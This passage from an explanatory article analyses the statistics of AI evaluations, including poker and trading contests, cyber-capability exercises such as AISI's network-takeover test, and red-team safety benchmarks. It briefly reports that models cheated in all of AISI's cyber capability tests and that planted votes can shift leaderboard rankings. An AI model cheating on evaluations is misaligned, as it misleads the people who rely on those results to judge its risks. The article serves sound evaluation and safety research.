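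Confidence intervals are the usual protection against reading too much into a narrow lead, but they assume that the votes are honest and come from the right population. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a few hundred planted votes, out of about 1.7 million, could significantly change the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. In another study, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. To guard against both chance and manipulation, a leaderboard could give closely matched models a shared rank and report how few votes would change that rank.

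## What have noisy contests shown about today's language models?

Poker provides the most careful measurements of how language models perform when luck plays a large part. Two poker tests from 2026 gave results for Grok 4 that differ by far more than noise can explain. Contests in trading, business and forecasting are harder to interpret because nobody can calculate how lucky each result was.

### Five thousand hands against a near-optimal program

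In the GTO Wizard Benchmark, each model plays 5,000 hands against a program that approximates perfect play. In 2022 this program beat Slumbot, a former computer poker champion, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues correct the models' results for luck with AIVAT:

| Player | Result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
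| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 |
| *Always fold* | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 |
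| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 |

The standard errors come from the paper's appendix because the ± figures in its main table are inconsistent. The caption labels them standard deviations of the match, but they are one standard error for the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models and 1.96 standard errors, the half-width of a 95% interval, for every other player. The table therefore lists GPT-5.4 at ±3.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 at ±8.6, which makes Claude's result look more than twice as uncertain, although the actual standard errors are 3.7 and 4.4.

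The mix-up also seems to have changed the appendix's ranking, which orders players by the lower end of their 95% intervals. The appendix ranks GPT-5.4 without reasoning above the player who always folds, whose lower end is −67.9. GPT-5.4's lower end is −64.4 if its interval extends one standard error, but −71.0 if it extends 1.96, which would put it below the folding player.

The top five entries are effectively tied. The gap between the first and the fifth is 6.2 bb/100, with a standard error of 6.0. If GPT-5.3's lead of 4.3 bb/100 over Claude Opus 4.6 is real, confirming it with 80% power would take about 60,000 hands from each model. That would cost about $16,000 at the prices Provost and colleagues paid.

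Some larger differences are clear. GPT-5.3 at its highest setting is ahead of both Gemini 3 models by at least about three standard errors. GPT-5.4 loses 40 bb/100 less with extra-high reasoning than with none, a difference of about five standard errors. GPT-5.3 improved on GPT-4 by 120 bb/100 in under three years, or about nine standard errors.

The player who always folds lost 64.6 bb/100 instead of the usual 75, probably because the program sometimes folds first and gives up its own small bet. GPT-5.4 without reasoning, Grok 4 and GPT-4o did slightly better than always folding, but by no more than one standard error. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Nano did clearly worse.

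Before the correction for luck, Claude Opus 4.6 was 20.9 bb/100 ahead in chips, and GPT-5.4 at its highest setting was also ahead. A reader who saw only the chip counts might have concluded that two language models had beaten a superhuman poker program.

### 180,000 hands among language models

*Game Arena* had ten language models play one another. Each pair played 20,000 hands with duplicate dealing, so each model played about 180,000. The hands came in episodes of 100, and within an episode each model received a record of the earlier hands, including the opponent's private cards. The models had instructions to play a near-optimal strategy by default and to deviate when they could exploit the opponent.

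| Model | Result (bb/100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 |

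First and last place are secure. GPT-5.2 leads o3 by about three standard errors and won more than half its matches against every opponent. The order of o3 and Grok 4 is uncertain. *Game Arena* puts Grok 4 at the bottom of the top tier and Claude Opus 4.5 at the top of the middle tier, but that boundary is also uncertain because Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 9.5 bb/100 apart, with a standard error of about 7.

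GPT-5.2's interval implies a standard error of 3.6 bb/100, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 3.7 in the other test. *Game Arena* needed 36 times as many hands to reach that precision. The rules differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it shows that AIVAT leaves much less luck in the results than duplicate dealing does.

The results add up to zero, apart from rounding, so GPT-5 mini's heavy losses added an average of 10.5 bb/100 to the scores of the other nine models. A model's score depends partly on how much it wins from the weakest player.

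### Why Grok 4's rank changes

Three models took part in both tests, and Grok 4 moved from last among them to first:

| Model | Against the near-optimal program | Against other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +27.1 |

Against the program, Grok 4 did 30 bb/100 worse than Gemini 3 Pro (3.5 standard errors). Against other language models, it did 42 bb/100 better than Gemini 3 Pro (more than six standard errors). Luck is very unlikely to explain either result. Grok 4's expected result depends on its opponents, and the two tests used different ones.

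Its style of play suggests why. When the opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 raised again 57% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Raising that often means raising with many weak hands, which is profitable only if the opponent folds too often.

Suppose the opponent raises to 2.5 big blinds and Grok 4, which has already put in 1, raises to 10 with a hopeless hand. It risks 9 more big blinds to win the 3.5 in the pot. If it loses whenever the opponent continues, the raise breaks even when the opponent folds 72% of the time. Compared with folding, the raise gains an average of 1 big blind against someone who folds 80% of the time and loses an average of 2.75 against someone who folds half the time.

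Grok 4's winnings also came from a few opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided pairing in the test, but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Each pairing counts for a ninth of the final score, so a model that won 244 bb/100 from one opponent and broke even against the other eight would finish at +27, the same as Grok 4.

The tests differed in their rules and settings as well as their opponents. *Game Arena* used stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200, showed the models their opponents' cards after each hand, and let them learn within an episode. It also used the model's default settings, while Provost and colleagues set Grok 4 to high reasoning. Isolating the effect of the opponent would require running Grok 4 against both kinds of opponent under the same rules. Until then, "Grok 4 is good at poker" is too vague to be right or wrong.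 *Game Arena* is the more relevant test for choosing a model to play against weak opponents, and the GTO Wizard Benchmark is more relevant for strong ones.

### Written guidance

A language model may have learned good poker strategy and still fail to apply it. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tried to prevent such mistakes without training the model or letting it consult a poker-solving program.

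Before each decision, ordinary software works out facts such as how strong the cards are and what the betting so far implies. It then selects relevant advice from a library that experienced players wrote for 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting sequences. The software also gives each hand a budget for betting and calling. A pair that uses the highest shared card, for instance, is usually strong enough to bet in two rounds but not in three. Large bets use up more of the budget, and the software removes options that the hand no longer justifies. The language model then chooses from the remaining options.

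Li and colleagues tested this system against the GTO Wizard program. The table shows their results converted to bb/100, and each ± is one standard error.

| Model | Without guidance | With guidance | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | 49% |
| *Rules with no language model* | | −13.2 ± 1.9 | |

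The improvement is about 2.3 standard errors for GPT-5.5, 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.2 for Claude Opus 4.7, so the last one could be luck. Averaging all three, with more weight on the more precise results, gives a gain of 8.8 bb/100 with a standard error of 2.6, which is good evidence that the guidance helps. The percentages are much less certain than they look, because GPT-5.5's 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 14 bb/100.

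In the last row, the software took the first option that its rules allowed, and it did as well as GPT-5.5 without guidance. GPT-5.5 with guidance beat the rules alone by 7.5 bb/100, or 2.6 standard errors, so the model's own judgement probably contributed. For the two Claude models, the difference from the rules alone is within the noise, so their improvement could have come entirely from the experts' rules.

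In the unaided results, GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-5.3 by only 1.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 4.8, so the difference may be noise. Li and colleagues see it as a paradox and suggest that deeper reasoning may make it harder for a model to decide which principle to follow. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3, 2.8 bb/100, is also within the noise.

The paper's title describes the play as "expert-level". With guidance, GPT-5.5 lost much less to this program than Slumbot did, which is impressive for a system without poker training. But no human experts played in the test, so it can't show how the system compares with them.

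### Newer models

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended *Game Arena*'s poker contest to 28 models, with results up to October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 439 Elo points, followed by two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412, and then Claude Fable 5.1 with 379. Two of the top three models across all the games in the study, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, have no poker results yet.

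The three OpenAI models are clearly ahead of the rest, but their order is less certain. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 22 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. A lead of that size means winning 53% of episodes.

The new ratings count how many 100-hand episodes a model wins, regardless of margin. That would hurt a model like Grok 4, which won a lot from a few opponents, but Grok 4 isn't among the 28 models rated. Five models appear in both *Game Arena* tables, and they finish in the same order under both scoring methods: GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

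Even a contest this large can't detect the edges that matter to professionals. The earlier results imply a standard deviation of about 15 big blinds per hand, or 150 per episode. At that level of noise, a player with an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would win about 51.3% of episodes. That corresponds to 9 Elo points, which is within the margin of error for most models, whose 95% intervals extend 12 to 20 points each way.

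The contest was also expensive. It took about 30,000 episodes, or 3 million hands, and cost roughly $1 million. To save money, Plomecka and colleagues use a scheduler that spends less on pairs of models whose order already seems clear. Each pair can play up to 200 episodes. Every few minutes the scheduler calculates *q*, its confidence that the model now in front is really the better one. It leaves the limit alone until *q* passes 0.95, and then keeps only this fraction of it:

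$$1 - \left(\frac{q-0.95}{0.05}\right)^3.$$

The pair still plays 78% of its episodes at a confidence of 0.98, and about 49% at 0.99. The scheduler cut the number of poker episodes by 60% compared with giving every pair 200.

Checking this often could let a lucky early lead end a comparison too soon. Reducing play gradually makes that less likely than stopping at the first favourable result, and play can resume if confidence falls. In simulated tournaments, 99.87% of the pairs with *q* above 0.95 were in the right order. But mistakes are probably more common in poker, because the models' ratings are closer together. Their standard deviation was about 85 points in the poker table, compared with 220 for the simulated models in the main test. Plomecka and colleagues compared the scheduler with a complete set of real games only for chess.

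### Smaller poker contests

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, seated seven models at the same table for 50 sessions of 20 hands. Each model started every session with $1,000 in chips. To judge a total, multiply the standard deviation of one session by √50:

| Model | Total result | Standard error of the total | Result in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +$15,730 | $5,060 | +3.1 |
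| Grok 4 | +$3,705 | $3,220 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −$937 | $2,750 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −$1,060 | $3,570 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −$2,095 | $2,650 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-max | −$2,785 | $2,780 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K2 | −$12,558 | $2,970 | −4.2 |

Claude's profit and Kimi's loss are too large to plausibly be luck. Singla and colleagues call the four models below Grok 4 statistically tied. Grok 4 belongs in that group, since its result is also compatible with breaking even.

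The paper also tested whether notes from earlier sessions help a model, using ten pairs of sessions for each of three models. GPT-5.4 appeared to do better with the notes, while Kimi and Claude appeared to do worse. The P values were 0.120, 0.099 and 0.087, so none of these effects is significant by itself. If the three tests were independent, results this strong would occur together by luck only about 3% of the time. This suggests, weakly, that memory matters, but the evidence is too limited to support the claim in the paper's summary about which models it helps.

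Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) tested 17 models at tables of ten players. Each game lasted 100 hands, and a model that lost all its chips was out until the next game. The first ten models played with ten different sets of cards and ten seating plans for each set. Vals AI describes the results as extremely noisy. The model that won under one seating plan went out early under another. In one example, different models held the same pair of aces with the same shared cards, and their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a win of 467.

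GPT-5.2 came first with a TrueSkill rating of 1,132, and DeepSeek V3.2 had 1,090. If Vals AI kept TrueSkill's usual allowance for luck, the 42-point gap means GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek in about 57% of games. GPT-5.2 also won the *Game Arena* contest, which makes its first place more believable. DeepSeek lost money there, but it was playing one opponent at a time.

### Live trading

A trading contest can't use AIVAT, because nobody knows the odds of each price movement, and it can't replay the same month with different luck. In late 2025, a contest called Alpha Arena gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won with a gain of about 22%.

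The Sharpe ratio is a common way to compare return with risk. It is the average annual return, above what a safe investment would earn, divided by the standard deviation of annual returns. If returns are independent over time, the average gain grows in proportion to the number of years, *T*, while the standard deviation grows only with √*T*. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of *S* will therefore finish, on average, about

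$$z = S\sqrt{T}$$

standard errors above zero. Seventeen days is 0.047 years, and the square root of that is 0.216. To reach 1.96 standard errors, a trader needs a Sharpe ratio of 1.96/0.216, or about 9. Many professional investors would be happy with a ratio of 1 over the long run.

| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach 1.96 standard errors on average | Time for 80% power | Chance of a loss over 17 days |
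|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 years | 31 years | 46% |
| 1 | 3.8 years | 7.8 years | 41% |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 26% |
| 9 | 17 days | 5 weeks | 3% |

Recording the results every hour instead of every day leaves *z* the same. It provides 24 times as many returns, but the average return per period is 24 times smaller and the standard deviation of those returns is only √24 times smaller, so the effects cancel. More frequent records give a better estimate of how risky the trading is, but only a longer contest gives more evidence about the average return.

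Looking only at the winner makes luck even harder to rule out. Suppose six traders have no skill and each one's returns have an annual standard deviation of 100%, which is plausible for cryptocurrency trading with borrowed money. Over 17 days the standard deviation is about 22%. The best of six independent results is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would typically gain about 27%. Qwen3-Max's 22% gain is therefore no evidence of trading skill.

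Comparing two models takes even longer, unless they hold similar positions so that market movements partly cancel out. The most useful change would be to run many copies of each model over many separate periods. Running copies at the same time would average out the randomness in the model's decisions, but not the luck of the market, which all the copies would share.

Seventeen days is too short to rank models reliably by profit, but a contest of that length can still show that a model trades too often, pays too much in fees or takes risks that its instructions forbid. An evaluator can see these problems directly in the record.

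### Simulated businesses

In Vending-Bench, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Because the business is simulated, the test can be repeated. In the original tests in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than the $500 it started with. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misunderstood when a delivery would arrive.

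With only five runs, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, so a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. With five runs, 2.78 standard errors equals 1.24 standard deviations of a single run. If two models have five runs each, their true averages need to be about two standard deviations apart to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five runs are therefore enough to tell a model that usually makes a profit from one that almost never does, but not enough to tell two competent models apart.

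The average also hides how much results vary between runs, which a business owner might care about most. One model could earn a steady $2,000, while another earns $2,750 in four runs out of five and nothing in the fifth. The second has the higher average, $2,200, but few owners would choose it. Readers can see the difference only if the evaluator publishes the result of every run.

### Forecasting

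Forecasting contests are easier to judge than trading contests because everyone can answer the same questions. Luck still matters because each event either happens or doesn't, so a good forecast can look bad afterwards.

Suppose that a series of events each has a true probability of 70%. Alice always says 70% and Ben always says 60%. A common scoring rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. When the event happens, Alice scores ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 more than Ben. When it doesn't, she scores 0.288 less. Her average advantage is

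$$0.7 \times 0.154 - 0.3 \times 0.288 = 0.022,$$

and the standard deviation of the difference on one question is 0.20. By the sample-size rule, it takes almost 700 independent questions to detect Alice's advantage with 80% power, even though she is exactly right every time and Ben is always 10 points off. If one election or interest-rate decision settles several questions at once, the contest needs even more.

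The forecasting website Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Metaculus considers a statistical tie. The result doesn't show that either team is better or that the two are equally skilled.

The change over time is easier to interpret. The professionals' lead was also small in spring 2026, down from about 20 points a year earlier. There was almost no gap in two successive comparisons, so it is unlikely that the bots just had one lucky season.

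## What can a handful of trials show about a dangerous capability?

A test of a dangerous capability usually begins by checking whether the model can do the task at all. Each attempt may be long and expensive, so evaluators often make only about ten. A typical example is "The Last Ones", an exercise from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

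### Which success rates fit the results

The per-attempt success rate, *p*, is the probability that one independent attempt succeeds. If *p* is the same every time, the probability of exactly *s* successes in *n* attempts is

$$\binom{n}{s}\,p^s(1-p)^{n-s}.$$

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval leaves out only the success rates that would make the observed result very unlikely. For 3 successes in 10 trials, it runs from 6.7%, where three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, to 65%, where three or fewer would be equally rare. Mythos Preview's true success rate could therefore have been anywhere from about one in fifteen to about two in three.

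If every attempt fails, the results give only an upper limit. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and setting this to 5% gives

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an AI fails all ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This limit is one-sided, with all of the 5% error at the upper end. The two-sided interval runs up to 31%. For longer tests, the rule of three puts the one-sided upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is therefore about 3% after a hundred failures and 1% after three hundred.

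Ten attempts are also too few for most comparisons. Suppose one model succeeds 3 times in 10 and another 6 times in 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60% requires roughly 40 attempts from each model.

A simple Bayesian analysis starts from a flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the average estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this is 33%, with a 95% range of 11% to 61%. The model with 6 successes has a 90% probability of being better than the model with 3, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

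When there are no successes, the choice of prior matters much more. With a flat prior, an evaluator who has seen ten failures should put a 90% probability on at least one success in the next hundred attempts. But a flat prior assumes from the start that the success rate is probably above 10%. Suppose another evaluator starts with a 50% belief that the model can't do the task at all and spreads the other 50% evenly over all success rates. After the same ten failures, this evaluator should be 92% sure that the model can't do the task and put only a 7.5% probability on at least one success in the next hundred attempts. Ten failures aren't enough to show whether the model can't do the task or just rarely succeeds, so each evaluator's estimate depends mostly on what they believed beforehand.

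### The dispute over normal approximations

Many evaluators calculate intervals with the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommended it for language models in 2024, but it can be very inaccurate in small tests. If a model fails all ten attempts, the observed rate is zero, so the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model can never succeed.

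Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should stop using the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation in large samples. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and known success rates, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time.

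That figure averages over all success rates, and the method does much worse when successes are rare. If a model's true rate is 5%, the normal interval from ten attempts contains it only 40% of the time, mainly because 60% of such tests produce no successes.

Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, have the same problem, since resampling ten failures always gives ten failures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the flat-prior Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate *p* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but it calculates the standard error from *p* instead of from the observed rate. The interval therefore still has some width when every trial fails.

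| Successes in 10 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Flat-prior Bayesian | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0.2% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% | 7% to 65% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide, because it usually contains the true rate more than 95% of the time. But it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, which is useful when the worry is a rare but dangerous success. Choosing among the last three columns matters much less than avoiding the first.

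Bowyer and colleagues disagree with the earlier advice less than their paper's title suggests. They accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But they argue that nobody knows exactly how large a sample it needs to be safe, while the alternatives are just as easy to calculate and do no worse in large samples. When they simulated tests with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every sample size.

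Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for small tests, after simulating tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This is a sensible precaution for comparing models, but it would rule out an interval for a typical cyber exercise, where the exact method still works and the width of the interval is important information.

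### One success and many failures

A single genuine success proves that a model can do the task under the test conditions. Repeated failures only lower the upper limit on how often it succeeds, so they can't rule out the capability, however many there are.

In July 2026, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The exact interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, so the test hardly measures how reliable Kimi K3 is. The two institutes nevertheless concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access. One success is enough for that conclusion, but it doesn't show that Kimi K3 could attack a well-defended network, because the exercise has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

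The success has to be genuine. The model may have cheated, or the scoring software may have marked a failure as a success. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a false success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Someone therefore needs to read the record of any surprising success and, ideally, try to reproduce the result.

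### What happens when someone can try again

An attacker may care only whether at least one of *k* attempts works. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A false all-clear is a test that sees no dangerous success although the true success rate is high enough to matter. The table compares the chance of one in a ten-attempt test with the prospects of someone who can try a hundred times:

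| True success rate | All ten test attempts fail | At least one success in 100 attempts | Test attempts needed to keep false all-clears below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 10% | 2,995 |

At a rate of 5%, a ten-attempt test will probably see nothing, yet an attacker with a hundred attempts is almost certain to succeed.

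A hundred attempts needn't cost much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one full run of a cyber exercise, using 100 million tokens (fragments of text), costs about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred runs would cost about $120 to $8,500, depending on the model. If a model succeeds in 5% of runs, evaluators need 59 runs to keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%. At the same prices, those runs would cost about $5,000 with Opus 4.6 and $70 with DeepSeek, not counting staff time to check them.

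Retries also narrow the gap between models. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in thirty attempts, while a model with a 70% rate is almost certain to. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they counted a question as solved if any of ten attempts was right. Llama-4-Maverick then looked about as good as DeepSeek-R1, which none of their other measures suggested.

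The formula assumes that a failed attempt does not affect the next one and that the attacker can recognise success. On a real network, a failure might alert the defenders, who could block the attacker. But an attacker can also move to another network.

### Results from The Last Ones

These are AISI's published results for The Last Ones, the latest from July 2026, with exact 95% intervals. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

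| Model | Complete successes | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| Best model in the July comparison | 7 | 35% to 93% |

When AISI published GPT-5.5's first result, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described the model as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. That may have been right, and GPT-5.5 did better on some shorter tasks. But GPT-5.5's 2 successes against Mythos Preview's 3 are no evidence of either a gap or near-equality, because Mythos Preview's true success rate could be about 40 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's or about 25 points lower.

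AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the newer version of Mythos Preview as stronger than the first. The newer version succeeded 6 times on one exercise and the first version 3 times, which isn't enough by itself to show an improvement. The newer version also completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version never completed it. If the first version also had ten attempts, a difference that large would occur by luck 21% of the time between equally good models. Both results favor the newer version, so AISI is probably right, but the evidence that it improved is weaker than the evidence that it can do both exercises.

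The improvement from earlier models to Mythos Preview is clearer. Opus 4.6's ten failures aren't enough to show that it was worse than the first version of Mythos Preview, but AISI had made 40 full-length attempts with six earlier models, and all of them failed. If Mythos Preview had been no better than those models as a group, the chance of all three successes falling among its ten attempts would have been only about 0.6%.

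Counting completed steps gives more information than counting complete successes. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the most capable US models averaged 28.5, which supports the institutes' conclusion that Kimi K3 is well behind.

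The number of steps a model completes doesn't show why it stopped, though. AISI notes that it may have lacked the cyber skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failures gave almost no evidence about whether it could attack the equipment. AISI also found that the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so its success rate could be higher with more tokens.

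### Testing the independence assumption

All of these calculations rely on attempts being independent and having the same success rate. Repeated runs of the same model on the same exercise nearly meet these conditions if nothing carries over between runs, but attempts at different tasks usually don't.

Data from the research non-profit METR show the difference. METR runs each model six times on every task in a large set, mostly software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on these about half the time overall, but it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only 1.6% of tasks and failed all six times on another 1.6%.

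Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% success rate on each task in the mixed third. Ten attempts at one randomly chosen task would then produce at least one success about 67% of the time, because retries don't help with the tasks that GPT-5 always fails. Treating every attempt as an independent coin toss would give 99.9%. That higher figure is right for an attacker who tries ten different targets, because each target is a fresh draw. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the attacker has to break into one particular network or would be satisfied with any of them.

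Repeated runs on the same task also add less information than their number suggests. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the effective number of attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

In the GPT-5 example, ρ is about 0.67, so 180 runs (six on each of 30 tasks) give an estimate of success on tasks of this kind that is only about as precise as one from 42 independent attempts.

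### False all-clears in safety benchmarks

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to sets of prompts that test whether a model gives harmful answers, counting each harmful answer as a success. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts, AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, has a 0.5% chance of finding none. If the true rate is 0.1%, that chance is 59%. Even the largest of the eight sets Kaur examined, with 2,100 prompts, would miss a 0.1% rate 12% of the time and a 0.001% rate 98% of the time.

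Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks have some value. They can rule out common failures but not very rare ones, and developers can calculate before running a test how rare a failure it could rule out. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is more informative than reporting only that no harmful answers appeared.

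Putting a limit on one model's rate is also easier than showing that a second model has a lower one. At a harm rate of 1%, AdvBench is large enough to make a false all-clear very unlikely. But it has only a 23% chance of detecting that a new model has halved that rate. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

For harms that aren't too rare, Kaur finds that a clean result, with no harmful answers, is stronger evidence of a low rate than a single harmful answer is. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of 14. One harmful answer also favours the lower rate, by a factor of 7, because the higher rate would typically produce about five. Kaur treats whether the model can produce a harmful answer at all as a separate question, and one such answer proves that it can.

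The number of attempts can also mislead. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, has made one attempt. A second independent attempt would require the expert to start again or someone else to try. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which gives 4 problem cases among 328 prompts. The exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. The interval therefore applies to the rate per prompt, not the rate per answer that users would see.

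A failed attempt is more informative if the test usually succeeds when the capability is present. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, a model that evaluators already know has the capability. Suppose a team of experts can draw out a dangerous ability 90% of the time when a model has it and wrongly reports it 10% of the time when the model doesn't. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model has the ability by nine. Getting equally strong evidence from a fixed set of prompts could take thousands of prompts, about 4,400 to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The exercise The Last Ones had no positive control until Mythos Preview solved it, so before then an evaluator couldn't be sure that any current model could finish it within the limits.

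A model may also fail because of a poor prompt or a lack of effort, and no interval covers that possibility.

### Why a few long tasks make time horizons uncertain

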